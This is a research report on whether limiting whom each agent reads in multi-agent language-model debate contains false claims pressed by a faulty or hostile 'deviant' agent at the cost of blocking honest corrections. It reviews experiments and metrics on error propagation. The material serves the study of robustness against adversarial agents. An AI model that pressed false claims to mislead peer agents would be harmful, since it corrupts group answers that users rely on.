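# Sparse communication in multi-agent debate: containing false claims at the cost of lost corrections

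## What does it mean to limit whom each agent hears?

Multi-agent debate gets one answer from several language models. A designer puts the same question to a handful of agents, each a copy of a language model with its own prompt. The agents answer, read one another's answers and revise, and the answer with the most votes at the end wins. Usually every agent reads every other. In sparse communication, the designer lets each agent read only a few of the others. This saves money, since providers charge by the token (the word fragment in which models read and write). Some researchers also propose it as a protection, because an agent that keeps pressing a wrong claim, whether it is faulty or hostile, has fewer readers. This report calls such an agent deviant, and calls agents that try to answer correctly honest, even when they are mistaken. But the missing links also keep honest agents from passing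 on a correction, meaning an answer or argument that would refute the false claim if others read it.

### The debate protocol

The procedure comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), which mostly used three copies of ChatGPT. Each agent first answers alone. A program then pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response, repeating this for a fixed number of rounds. *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) adds an explicit last step in which a majority vote among all the agents settles the answer if they still differ after the final round.

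In the version Li and colleagues use, all agents write at the same time, and each reads what its linked agents wrote in the previous round. Each step of reading and revising is an exchange. Li and colleagues count the independent answers as round 1, so the first exchange happens in round 2.

Reading each other's answers can make agents more accurate. On arithmetic expressions with six two-digit numbers, Du and colleagues got 69.0% correct from a majority vote among agents that never read each other, and 81.8% from a debate among three agents over two rounds. On grade-school word problems the gap was smaller (81.0% against 85.0%) and about the size of the error bars. They also found questions on which every agent started out wrong and the group still ended up right, which no vote over the first answers could have produced. These results come from 2023 models, but the concern about links is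 fairly general. If the gain comes from reading other agents, cutting links might lose some of it.

### The communication graph

To describe who reads whom, draw each agent as a point and put a line, or link, between two agents that can read each other's answers. The drawing is the communication graph. An agent's degree is the number of other agents it has links to. The density of the graph is the number of links divided by the largest number possible. With *N* agents there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so for *E* links the density is

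$$D = \frac{2E}{N(N-1)}$$

In a complete graph, every pair of agents has a link and *D* = 1. This is the default in the field. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 studies containing 151 debate designs and classed 72.2% of them as fully connected, though that figure includes debates between two agents, which have only one possible link.

In a ring, each agent has exactly two neighbors. A ring has as many links as agents, so its density is 2/(*N* − 1), which is 2/5 for six agents and about a tenth for twenty. A chain is a ring with one link removed, which leaves two ends. In a star, one agent in the middle is linked to all the others, which have no links to each other. The middle agent is a hub, meaning an agent linked to many or all of the others while those others have few links to each other.

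The table below compares the graphs for six agents. The last column gives the number of exchanges after which one agent's claim can have reached all the others.

| Graph | Links | Degree | Density | Exchanges to reach everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 15 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Four neighbors each | 12 | 4 | 4/5 | 2 |
| Three neighbors each | 9 | 3 | 3/5 | 2 |
| Ring | 6 | 2 | 2/5 | 3 |
| Star | 5 | 5 at the hub, 1 elsewhere | 1/3 | 1 from the hub, 2 from elsewhere |
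| Chain | 5 | 1 at the ends, 2 elsewhere | 1/3 | 5 from an end, 3 from the middle |

The star and the chain have the same density but behave very differently, so density alone does not determine how fast information spreads. Li and colleagues saw the effect of position when they put one stronger model among five weaker ones. From the center, the stronger model could pass its knowledge to all the weaker agents in one debate round. It needed two rounds from a position with a single link, because the central agent had to adopt the answer before passing it on. A deviant agent at the center would likewise reach all the others a round sooner.

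Some studies use these terms differently. Motger and colleagues define the ring and the chain with one-way links, so each agent reads only its predecessor, and a claim on a ring of six needs five exchanges to reach every agent. Timing also varies. In the survey, agents speak simultaneously in 47.0% of designs and take turns in 42.4%. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) have agents take turns along one-way links that never loop back. Each agent waits until the agents it reads have finished, so a claim can travel down a whole chain in one round, but a correction from the last agent never reaches the first. Exchange counts like those in the table do not apply to that design.

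### Six agents on a ring

If agent 1 is deviant in a two-way ring of agents numbered 1 to 6, its claim can reach agents 2 and 6 after one exchange, agents 3 and 5 after two, and agent 4, on the far side, after three. On a ring of any size, the claim can spread to two more agents per exchange, one in each direction, until the two fronts meet. The farthest agent is *N*/2 steps away, rounded down, so the claim needs at least that many exchanges to reach every agent. That is three exchanges for six or seven agents and ten for twenty. A debate on a six-agent ring that stops after two exchanges ends before the claim can reach agent 4.

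Now suppose agent 4 holds the correction. The correction also takes three exchanges to reach everyone, and the last agent it reaches is agent 1, which by assumption ignores it. Agents 2 and 6 need the correction most because they are next to the deviant agent, but they receive it only at the second exchange, one exchange after the false claim. Agents 3 and 5 receive the correction before the claim. On the complete graph, agents 2, 3, 5 and 6 read the claim and the correction together after the first exchange.

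These numbers are the earliest possible arrival times. Agent 3 reads agent 2 but not agent 1, so agent 2 must adopt the claim, or at least repeat it, to pass it on to agent 3. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) models this by distinguishing agents that have received a false claim from agents that assert it or pass it on. If agents 2 and 6 both reject agent 1's claim, it is contained, which in this report means that no agents adopt it beyond those the deviant agent reaches directly. In the complete graph, every agent reads the deviant agent directly in every round, so there are no agents beyond its direct reach. But the correction also depends on relays. If agent 4 does not persuade agents 3 and 5, agents 2 and 6 hear the false claim but not the correction.

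### Why cut links at all?

The easier argument for limiting whom each agent hears is that it saves messages and tokens. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026), which proposes a cap on how many neighbors each agent hears, notes that a complete graph carries *N*(*N* − 1) messages per round. With six agents, that is 30 messages per round, against 12 on a ring. With twenty agents, it is 380 against 40. Tokens fall by a smaller proportion than messages, presumably because every prompt also has to carry the question and the instructions. Li and colleagues found that six agents solving algebra problems used 41.5% fewer input tokens on a ring than on a complete graph, with comparable or better accuracy.

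The more ambitious argument for limiting whom each agent hears is that it contains false claims, but a link carries whatever the agent at the other end wrote, true or false. Niu and colleagues start from the premise that communication lets agents pool evidence and also lets errors spread. Shen and colleagues likewise treat the spread of errors and of useful insights as two effects of the same links.

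A link can do harm even when no agent is hostile. In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of the small model Qwen3-4B, running with different amounts of randomness, debated which verdict to give. When they disagreed at first, wrong peers talked the correct agent out of its answer in 35–40% of cases. Accuracy after debate was slightly lower than the model's accuracy alone (87.04% against 87.81%). Fewer links would have spared some of those correct agents, but would also have removed the route by which agents in Du and colleagues' experiments corrected each other. A designer who doesn't know beforehand which agent is wrong can't tell whether removing a random link will block a false claim or a correction.

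### Three outcomes that studies measure

Whether sparse communication "works" depends on what a study counts, and studies count three different things.

One measure is whether the group's final answer is correct, which Li and colleagues report as accuracy. Shen and colleagues use a variant in which they force one agent's output to be wrong or right, then check whether the final answer changes from correct to incorrect, or the reverse.

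Another measure is the number of agents misled. Niu and colleagues plant a false claim with one of six agents and count how many of its immediate neighbors accept it. On a subset of tasks, they also measure what share of the other five agents ever accept it. They test a ring, a graph where each agent has four neighbors, and a complete graph. This measure is the closest to containment, and it doesn't involve a vote.

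The remaining one is agreement, meaning whether the agents end up with the same answer and how many rounds that takes. Du and colleagues note that nothing guarantees agreement, although in practice their agents usually reached it. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests agreement and correctness in separate tasks. In a numerical game, the honest agents start at random positions on a line and succeed if they all gather at the same position, whichever it is. In a question-answering debate, they succeed only if the majority picks the correct option.

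The six-agent ring shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose that by the end agents 2 and 6 have adopted agent 1's false claim, while 3, 4 and 5 have kept the right answer. Two agents are misled, and there is no agreement. A vote among all six is tied three to three, so it needs a tie-breaking rule. If only honest agents are counted, as Ju and colleagues do in their debate task, the right answer wins three to two. If all five honest agents had adopted the claim, agreement would have been perfect even though the answer was wrong.

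Agreement among agents is weak evidence that their answer is correct, even when no agent is deviant. A majority vote is reliable when voters make their mistakes independently, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a proof by Estornell and Liu that majority voting can systematically lock in a wrong answer when the agents' errors are highly correlated.

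### The final vote, or the judge

In a majority vote, the deviant agent has one vote whether it sits at the hub of a star or at the end of a chain. Its links affect how many other agents it can persuade before the vote. With six voters, its own vote matters only when the honest agents are almost evenly split.

This makes it easy to credit the graph for an effect of the vote. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) checks for this mistake. The experimenters gave a false passage to some of three agents and let all three debate. They then repeated the test with the same number of misinformed agents, but had the three answer without reading each other. With one misinformed agent, the debate looked robust, but only because the other two agents diluted the wrong answer; the interaction added no protection. A group's correct answer despite one deviant agent is therefore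 not evidence that its graph contained the false claim. Showing containment requires comparing graphs or counting the agents misled.

Many debates end without a vote among the debaters. Of the 97 designs in the survey by Motger and colleagues that specify a rule for settling the answer, 46.4% use majority vote and 20.6% continue until everyone agrees. Across all 151 designs, 39.1% have a judge, a separate agent that reads the debate and makes the final decision, and 21.9% have a summarizer, which condenses the debate for the other agents or the judge.

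A judge or summarizer that reads every agent is a hub, even if the debaters form a ring. A judge that only decides at the end sends nothing back, so it does not help a claim spread among the debaters. But the deviant agent's messages still go directly to the judge, which decides the outcome. If a summarizer writes a digest for all the agents after every round, any claim or correction it includes reaches every agent without having to pass around the ring.

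*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) reports one study in which a judge did better than a majority vote when the debaters could not agree. It also warns that letting one agent decide exposes the group to that agent's biases, such as a preference for answers in a certain position. Motger and colleagues call the center of a star network a single point of failure. A designer who removes some of the links among six debaters but gives the full transcript to a seventh agent also creates a single point of failure.

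## Does sparse debate keep the accuracy of full debate?

On ordinary benchmark questions, a ring has usually scored within a few points of a complete graph, and sometimes above it. The claim goes back to experiments that Li and colleagues published in 2024, which Motger and colleagues still cite in 2026 as a systematic study of sparse debate. Those experiments used few questions and models that are now old. Later work also suggests that full debate may be a low standard, because a plain vote without any debate often does as well.

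### The 2024 experiments

Li and colleagues ran six agents, all copies of the same model, for five rounds on the complete graph, the ring and two graphs of intermediate density (4/5 and 3/5). GPT-3.5 agents worked on algebra problems from the MATH benchmark and grade-school word problems from GSM8K. GPT-4o agents worked on problems from MathVista, which combine mathematics with images. Each of these tests used 100 questions.

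Most of the randomness in a debate comes from the first round. Li and colleagues therefore generated the first answers once and reused them on every graph, so that no graph could benefit from luckier first answers. The table gives accuracy in percent and, in brackets, the reduction in input tokens relative to the complete graph.

| | MATH (algebra) | GSM8K | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among six agents, no debate | 60.0 | 80.0 | 53.0 |
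| Complete graph, density 1 | 64.0 ± 1.4 | 84.5 ± 1.5 | 58.2 ± 1.5 |
| Density 4/5 | 67.5 ± 2.0 (14.6%) | 83.5 ± 0.5 (12.7%) | 57.8 ± 1.9 (9.1%) |
| Density 3/5 | 63.0 ± 1.8 (29.2%) | 86.5 ± 1.5 (29.1%) | 55.4 ± 0.9 (20.0%) |
| Ring, density 2/5 | 66.0 ± 2.3 (41.5%) | 84.5 ± 0.8 (43.6%) | 59.4 ± 0.6 (33.1%) |

The ring was at least as accurate as the complete graph on all three tasks and used 33–44% fewer input tokens. But accuracy does not rise or fall steadily as links are removed, as it would if cutting links had a strong effect of its own. On MATH, accuracy rises when each agent loses one neighbor, falls below the complete graph's when each loses a second, and rises again on the ring. On GSM8K, the pattern of rises and falls is reversed.

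Li and colleagues made the same comparison six more times. GPT-3.5 did arithmetic and chose chess moves, and both GPT-3.5 and the smaller Mistral 7B judged pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. In all nine comparisons, the ring either matched the complete graph or beat it by at most two points. This consistency is better evidence than any single comparison. Density 3/5 came last in seven of the nine. It's hard to think of a reason why three neighbors would be worse than both two and four, so this may be noise or a peculiarity of that graph.

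### What a hundred questions can show

With 100 questions, two points of accuracy equal two questions. The margins in the table understate the uncertainty because every graph got the same questions and the same first answers, so they leave out how much the result would vary with a different hundred questions. For a single accuracy of about 65%, that variation alone adds a standard error of nearly five points.

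Comparing two graphs on the same questions is more precise than this, because questions that both get right or both get wrong drop out. Even if every question on which the two graphs differed favored the same graph, it would take six such questions to pass the usual 5% significance test. The largest gap in the table between the complete graph and any sparser one is 3.5 points.

These experiments can't establish that sparse debate is more accurate than full debate, or rule out that it is a few points less accurate. A loss that size would matter, because the complete graph beat voting by only four to five points. But the experiments do make a large drop in accuracy unlikely. This is supported by the larger samples of 500 questions each, where Mistral 7B scored 66.6% on the ring against 65.5% on the complete graph for helpfulness, and 61.7% against 60.7% for harmlessness.

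Two smaller tests gave similar results. With four agents on GSM8K, the complete graph scored 81.7 ± 0.9 and the ring 82.7 ± 1.2. In the second test, the graph changed at random each round. When each agent had a 2/5 chance of seeing any given answer, accuracy was 84.0 ± 1.7, compared with 84.5 ± 1.5 for the complete graph.

### More answers to read, for better or worse

To find out why agents that read less would do just as well, Li and colleagues tested a single agent outside a debate. They showed it *n* reference answers, as if other agents had written them, and controlled the share *p* that was correct. They then measured how often the agent answered correctly, *Q*(*n*, *p*). They varied *n* from two to five, to match the four graphs, and *p* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. They did this for three GSM8K questions, with 100 runs each.

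Reading more references pushes an agent harder toward whatever most of the other agents believe. Adding references made a correct answer more likely when most of them were right, and much less likely when most were wrong.

When every agent has the same number of links, each agent's answer is read equally often, so removing links does not change the average share of right answers that agents read. This could explain why accuracy stays roughly flat. Suppose two of six agents start out right. On the complete graph, 10 of the 30 answers read in the first exchange are right. On the ring, 4 of 12 are right, which is also a third. But each agent now reads two answers instead of five. If reading fewer answers lowers accuracy on easy questions and raises it on hard ones, the two effects may roughly cancel on a benchmark that mixes both.

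The ring also spreads the right answers less evenly. If the two agents that start with the right answer are neighbors, two of the other four read only wrong answers in the first exchange. On the complete graph, every agent reads at least one right answer.

Three questions are weak evidence for an explanation, and Li and colleagues present the test as a case study. They also observed that sparser debates take longer to reach agreement among all the agents, which might also help. They say they have no proof of why sparse debate works.

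### Does it matter which peers an agent reads?

Since 2024, researchers have proposed many methods for choosing links that are more sophisticated than a fixed ring. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, tested whether the added complexity helps. They ran eight agents for up to 14 rounds and let each agent read exactly two others per round, so the methods differed only in which two each agent read. On the ring, each agent read the same two peers throughout. In the simplest alternative, each agent drew two peers at random in every round. The more elaborate methods switched between patterns according to how much the agents disagreed, or learned from practice questions which links to keep.

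With GPT-4o-mini on five benchmarks, average accuracy was 76.27% with both the ring and the learned links, 76.53% with routing by disagreement, and 76.87% with random peers. All four methods used about 57,000 tokens per question. Some methods did best on single benchmarks, such as the learned links on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, but none did best consistently. Differences this small are well within the noise, since results on individual benchmarks varied by one to five points from run to run.

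Wang and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on three more models, the newest being GPT-5.6 Luna. On Luna, the ring and random peers both scored 84.67% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The ring scored 98.00% on GSM8K, compared with 98.67% for random peers, and 54.00% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 54.67%. Across four models and three benchmarks, neither the ring nor routing by disagreement was reliably better or worse than random peers.

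This is useful evidence on how to pick two peers, but Wang and colleagues do not test whether two are enough. They report no results for a complete graph or for a vote among agents that never read each other. They rely on earlier work, including the 2024 experiments, for the claim that sparse debate can match full debate. Their long debates are also an easy test of the ring, because an answer needs four exchanges to reach every agent in a ring of eight, and 14 rounds allow thirteen.

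### A comparison that includes a plain vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate on a complete graph, debate on a ring and a plain vote. It used five copies of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama3.1-8B, two small open models, on seven benchmarks of 100 to 300 questions each. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.05 | 62.03 |
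| Vote among five agents, no debate | 76.91 | 72.42 |
| Complete graph, two exchanges | 73.77 | 69.29 |
| Ring, two exchanges | 73.30 | 69.90 |
| Complete graph, five exchanges | 70.50 | 67.61 |
| Ring, five exchanges | 71.60 | 67.52 |

A different group, using different models, also found that the ring's average accuracy was close to the complete graph's. But both scored about three points or more below the vote, and longer debates were less accurate than short ones.

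Differences on individual benchmarks were larger than the averages suggest. On formal logic, the ring scored below the complete graph for both models and at every length tested, by 5 to 10 questions out of 126. On arithmetic with Qwen2.5-7B, it scored above the complete graph by 8 to 14 questions out of 100. The test with reference answers would suggest roughly the opposite. Formal logic was hard for these models (a single agent got fewer than half the questions right), so reading fewer answers should have protected the agents there. The two findings may not strictly conflict, because average accuracy doesn't show how many agents were right on each question, but the simple explanation based on easy and hard questions looks less convincing.

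The one large loss on a bigger model was with Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, where the ring scored 84.3% after two exchanges, against 94.0% for the complete graph. The ring caught up after one more exchange. Accuracy also varied widely among sparse designs. A third design, in which a central agent read all the answers and wrote the update, did much worse than either graph, and on average worse than a single agent.

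One possible reason that debate beat voting in 2024 but lost to it here is the way the scoring program finds the answer in an agent's text. When Choi and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K using the extraction method of Du and colleagues, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. Then they told every agent to write its final answer in a fixed format, which greatly reduced the number of correct answers that the program misread. Debate rose to 88.7%, but voting rose to 94.0%. They suspect that part of the gain from debate in earlier studies, including the one by Li and colleagues, came from such misreadings.

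Debate uses far more tokens than a vote among the same agents, so Li and colleagues also raised the number of voters from 6 to 30 on the two tasks of judging chatbot replies. The extra voters did not help, and debate stayed ahead by one or two points, which is only one or two questions out of 100.

### Why debate can leave accuracy where it was

Choi and colleagues also offer a theory of why debate adds so little. In their model, each agent has an urn of balls, with one color for each possible answer. To answer, the agent draws a ball at random and puts it back. It then reads its neighbors' answers, along with its own previous answer, and adds one ball of the matching color for each. The share of balls with the correct color is the agent's belief in the correct answer. The agent comes to believe more strongly in the answers it reads more often, without ever checking whether they are true.

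Call the agent's current belief *p*, the number of balls in its urn *S*, the number of answers it reads *n*, and the average belief of the agents that wrote them *q*. On average *nq* of the new balls will have the correct color, so the expected belief after the exchange is

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{next}}] = \frac{S\,p + n\,q}{S + n}$$

This is a weighted average of the agent's own belief and the beliefs of those it reads. On a complete graph of identical agents, everyone reads the same answers and adds the same balls, so all the urns stay identical and *q* always equals *p*. The expected belief after the exchange is then *p*. This makes the belief a martingale, meaning that any one debate can move the group toward or away from the right answer, but these shifts cancel out on average.

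The condition can fail on a ring, as Choi and colleagues show with an example of four agents. Each agent starts with two balls, one of them correct. Suppose that only agent 1 answers correctly at first. Agents 1, 2 and 4 read that answer and two wrong ones, so each then has two correct balls out of five. Agent 3, opposite agent 1, reads three wrong answers and has one correct ball out of five. The agents that agent 3 reads, itself included, now have an average belief of 1/3, so agent 3's belief is expected to rise from 1/5 to 1/4 in the next exchange and is no longer a martingale.

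Agents 2 and 4 both read agent 3, and their expected belief falls from 2/5 to 3/8. This cancels that gain, so the average over the four agents stays at 7/20. If all agents start with the same belief, the formula implies that each agent's expected belief, calculated before anyone has answered, stays at its starting value on any fixed graph, because each update only averages beliefs with the same expectation. Adding or cutting links in this model therefore does not change an agent's expected correctness.

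Debate can make a group's majority vote less accurate even when it leaves each agent's accuracy unchanged. If five agents each have a 60% chance of being right on a two-way question and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 68% of the time. If debate makes all five agree without making any of them more reliable, the vote is right only 60% of the time.

Real agents seem to fit the model only partly. Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds on the complete graph. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was nearly flat on most benchmarks but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. The series seems to start after the first exchange. On arithmetic, a Qwen2.5-7B agent working alone scored 81.4%, but the first value in the series is 54.0%. If the first exchange caused that drop, debate lowered accuracy on arithmetic instead of leaving it unchanged. On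 the ring, they found that expected accuracy on formal logic after each exchange was within about two points of the accuracy before it.

### When reading other agents does help

The urn model assumes that agents can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Agents that can check an argument should do better. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues, which gives conditions under which debate beats a majority vote. In that theory, if an agent has already given an answer that strongly fits the truth, expected correctness in the next round is higher than it would be without that answer.

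Other work changes the urn model so that right answers count for more. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) weights each answer by the confidence of the agent that gave it, and proves that expected belief in the right answer rises if confidence correlates with correctness. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), this belief rises because agents are trained to critique what they read, provided that their critiques favor the truth.

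In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that debate among copies of Qwen2.5-3B was little or no better than voting, as the martingale result would predict, while debate among copies of the newer Qwen3-4B stayed more accurate than voting. In their main comparison on Qwen3-4B, debate averaged 74.79% and voting with a matched computing budget averaged 71.58%. Most of that gap comes from one set of 60 moral questions, where debate scored 50% and voting 30%. Without that set, the lead would be under one percentage point.

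They also break down the gain over voting into parts, which is helpful for thinking about links. Sort the questions by the agents' first answers. Let *H* be the share of questions on which at least one agent is right but the vote is wrong, *M* the share on which no agent is right, and *V* the share on which the vote is already right. Debate then gets a fraction *R* of the first group right and a fraction *I* of the second, and spoils a fraction *L* of the third. The gain in accuracy over the vote is

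$$G = HR + MI - VL$$

The product *HR* is the value of corrections in which a correct minority persuaded the group, and *VL* is the damage from false claims that spread. Cutting links could plausibly lower both *R* and *L*, and if the two effects are about equal, *G* hardly changes. A study that reports only final accuracy would then find that sparsity makes no difference, even if the ring had blocked many corrections and equally many errors.

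Choi and colleagues ran one test in which corrections could not be undone. Whenever an agent gave the correct answer, the program locked it in for the rest of the debate. After five exchanges, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 82.9% on the complete graph and 83.6% on the ring, compared with 76.9% for the vote. These scores are only an upper limit because locking requires the answer key, and some of the gain comes from giving agents several tries. Still, the ring lost no accuracy even when right answers had a strong advantage. But every agent on a ring of five is within two steps of every other, so a larger ring would be a harder test.

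### What there is to lose

If agents mostly repeat what they hear, a designer can cut links with little loss of accuracy, but the remaining links add little accuracy either. The designer could instead cut every link and take a vote on the agents' first answers. This would use even less compute, and no false claim could spread from one agent to another. Anyone who defends a ring as a way to contain false claims therefore has to explain why it is better than no debate.

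The best reason to use debate is that it can let a correct minority change the group's answer, if the other agents are good enough to recognize that the minority is right. That ability probably improves with better models. It also makes missing links more harmful, because blocking a correction changes the result when the other agents would have accepted it.

None of these experiments included a deviant agent. The wrong answers came from honest agents, which make different mistakes on different questions and sometimes change their minds. A deviant agent's errors don't vary in this way, and it never changes its mind. In every round of the urn model, it adds a wrong ball to the urn of each agent that reads it. Those agents' expected belief in the right answer therefore falls, and debate is no longer neutral, regardless of the number of links. The experiments are therefore not evidence that a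 ring would still match a complete graph, as it does among honest agents, if the group included a deviant agent.

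## How much does sparsity block an injected error, and how much an injected correct answer?

Shen and colleagues planted wrong and right answers in debates and varied the links between agents. Removing links made both less likely to change the group's answer. On their score, which gives less weight to agents with many links, the effect was 19% for wrong answers and 10.5% for right ones, a difference that favors sparse communication. Without that weighting, both effects are much larger and may be about equal.

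### Forcing one agent's answer

Six GPT-3.5 agents, each with its own role and prompt, answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

Links in this design run one way, so on both the complete graph and the chain, an agent's answer can influence only the agents that speak later. All of them read it directly on the complete graph, but on the chain only the next agent does, and the rest depend on the agents in between to pass it on.

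To inject an error, Shen and colleagues took 500 questions that the group had answered correctly and changed one agent's instructions so that it gave a wrong answer. They checked whether the group's final answer became wrong. They started from the complete graph and removed links at random until only a chain was left.

To inject a correct answer, the researchers put it in one agent's prompt for each of 500 questions that the group had answered incorrectly, then checked whether the final answer became correct. This time they started from the chain and added links.

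In both tests, the chosen agent contradicts the answer that the group had settled on, so both measure how easily one dissenter can change a group's answer. But the test with the correct answer may underestimate how far corrections spread, because an agent given the answer to a question it can't solve may argue for it less well than an agent that had worked it out.

### From single flips to a score for the graph

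For one question, one graph and one agent, the Counterfactual Agent Propagation Effect, or CAPE, records whether forcing that agent's answer flips the group's result:

$$\text{CAPE}_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

CAPE averaged over many questions is a flip rate. A rate of 0.3 for agent 2 would mean that forcing agent 2's answer changed the group's result on 30% of the questions.

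The Total Counterfactual Topology Effect, or TCTE, combines the agents into one score for the graph. With *N* agents, and *d* for the degree of each,

$$\text{TCTE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{CAPE}_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}$$

The degree has to count links in both directions, since otherwise the formula would divide by zero for the first or last agent to speak. Shen and colleagues include the square root to normalize for highly connected agents being more likely to spread their influence.

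For wrong answers, TCTE was highest on the complete graph and up to 19% lower on the chain. For right answers, it was lowest on the chain and 10.5% higher on the complete graph. The same pattern held across a star, a layered graph, a random graph and graphs from two existing link-pruning methods, with sparse graphs resisting errors better and dense graphs passing on right answers better.

*Contagion Networks* (2026) studied a different question, how agents pick up each other's preferences when they evaluate work, but its results were similar when all the agents ran on the same model. Preferences faded along a chain, where an agent met at most one carrier of the preference per round, and grew stronger on a complete graph. But in groups that mixed different models, preferences grew stronger in every configuration tested, so the protection may depend on whether the agents share a model.

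### Taking out the weights

The weighting in TCTE lowers the score of a dense graph even if its agents flip the answer just as often. On a complete graph of six, every agent has degree 5 and therefore a weight of 1/√5, or 0.447. On a chain, the two end agents have degree 1 and the four in the middle have degree 2, so the average weight is

$$\frac{2 \times 1 + 4 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}}{6} \approx 0.805$$

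Suppose forcing any agent flipped the group's answer on 40% of questions, on both the complete graph and the chain. The complete graph would score 0.40 × 0.447 = 0.18 and the chain 0.40 × 0.805 = 0.32. The chain would look almost twice as sensitive, although the flip rates are identical.

In the experiment, the complete graph scored higher despite this handicap, for both wrong and right answers, so its flip rates must also have been higher, and by more than the scores suggest. If the 19% and 10.5% are relative changes, we can estimate the flip rates by dividing each score by the average weight on its graph. The table shows the chain's results as a share of the complete graph's. The last column gives a range because some positions on the chain may cause more flips than others. The low end assumes that all the flips come from the two end agents, and the high end assumes that they all come from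 the middle four.

| Planted answer | TCTE | Flip rate, all positions alike | Flip rate, possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.36–0.51 |
| Right | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40–0.57 |

On this reading, the chain stopped roughly half of the injected answers that would have changed the result on a complete graph, whether they were wrong or right. The ranges overlap so much that the experiment gives no reason to think sparsity blocks errors more than corrections.

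The percentages may instead be differences in points, which would mean TCTE fell by 0.19 for wrong answers. Shen and colleagues don't specify which, but they often write "%" for points elsewhere. For example, they call a rise in accuracy from 62.71% to 67.82% a 5.11% improvement.

If the fall of 0.19 is in points, the complete graph must have scored at least 0.19. Dividing that by the weight of 0.447 gives a flip rate of at least 42%, the share of questions on which one agent out of six would have overturned a correct group. That seems high, though GPT-3.5 agents may be that easy to sway.

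If it is correct, the chain's protection was stronger than the table shows. TCTE on a complete graph of six can't exceed 0.447, the score when every forced answer flips the result. The chain would then have scored at most 0.257 for wrong answers, which means a flip rate of at most about 32% if all positions are alike. The same calculation for right answers gives at most 43%. Because these are upper limits, we can't tell from them which kind of answer the chain blocked more.

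Under either reading, the chain blocked roughly half or more of both the wrong and the right answers that would have changed the result on the complete graph.

### Why the two percentages can't be subtracted

A chain prevents 19% of the harm on questions that the group gets right and gives up 10.5% of the benefit on questions that it gets wrong. Because these percentages apply to different questions, subtracting one from the other doesn't give a net gain of 8.5%, even apart from the weighting.

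Shen and colleagues used 500 questions of each kind, but real benchmarks don't have equal numbers. In a separate test on 1,000 MMLU questions, their chains and complete graphs of GPT-3.5 agents got between 62% and 65% right. For groups like these, questions a false claim could spoil are more than one and a half times as common as questions a correction could fix.

To compare harm and benefit, let *a* be the share of questions that the group would get right without any intervention. Let *u* be the chance that an agent puts forward a new wrong answer on one of these, and *v* the chance that it puts forward a new right answer on one of the others. If *F*<sub>wrong</sub> and *F*<sub>right</sub> are the two flip rates, the change in accuracy is

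$$\Delta = (1-a)\,v\,F_{\text{right}} - a\,u\,F_{\text{wrong}}$$

A chain that halves both flip rates also halves Δ, whether Δ is positive or negative. This helps if new errors do more harm than new corrections do good, and hurts otherwise. An agent that is always wrong has *u* = 1 and *v* = 0, so fewer links can only help against it. But the missing links also reduce *F*<sub>right</sub> for the honest agents.

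The experiment did not plant an error and a correction in the same debate, so it doesn't measure how they compete directly. The questions that the group had answered correctly come closer to such a test, because most of the other agents presumably started with the right answer. Extra links carried those right answers as well as the false claim, but the false claim was still more successful on the complete graph than on sparser ones. This is the experiment's best evidence that sparsity can protect a group that is already mostly right.

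Some of the flips probably happened by chance rather than because of the planted answer. Language models answer with some randomness, so a group that got a question right once may get it wrong on a second run. Shen and colleagues report no control in which they reran the questions without forcing an agent. If chance flips were equally common on both graphs, they made the graphs look more alike than they are, and the chain blocked more of both kinds of answer than the estimates above suggest.

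Removing links can either correct or spoil the answer in a single debate. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes four questions on which a pruning method removed one agent and cut the links in the graph from six to two. The answer went from wrong to right on one question. It went from right to wrong on another because the smaller graph had lost knowledge that the other agents needed and kept a misleading path. On a third, the remaining agents all shared the same error, so removing links couldn't help. These are illustrations, and even the improvement may have been luck because the agents' answers were resampled.

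### Does accuracy peak in between?

Shen and colleagues also measured ordinary accuracy on MMLU at each density and found that it was highest at moderate density. They suggest that a moderately sparse graph stops enough errors while letting enough good answers through. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) cites the accuracy peak as an experimental optimum between the extremes.

If removing links reduces the spread of errors and corrections in the same proportion, the best graph is either the sparsest, if errors matter more, or the densest, if corrections do. A peak at intermediate sparsity requires the two to fall at different rates. For example, the first links removed might stop many errors and few corrections, while the last ones stop few errors and many corrections. The percentages for the chain and the complete graph can't show this because they cover only the two extremes.

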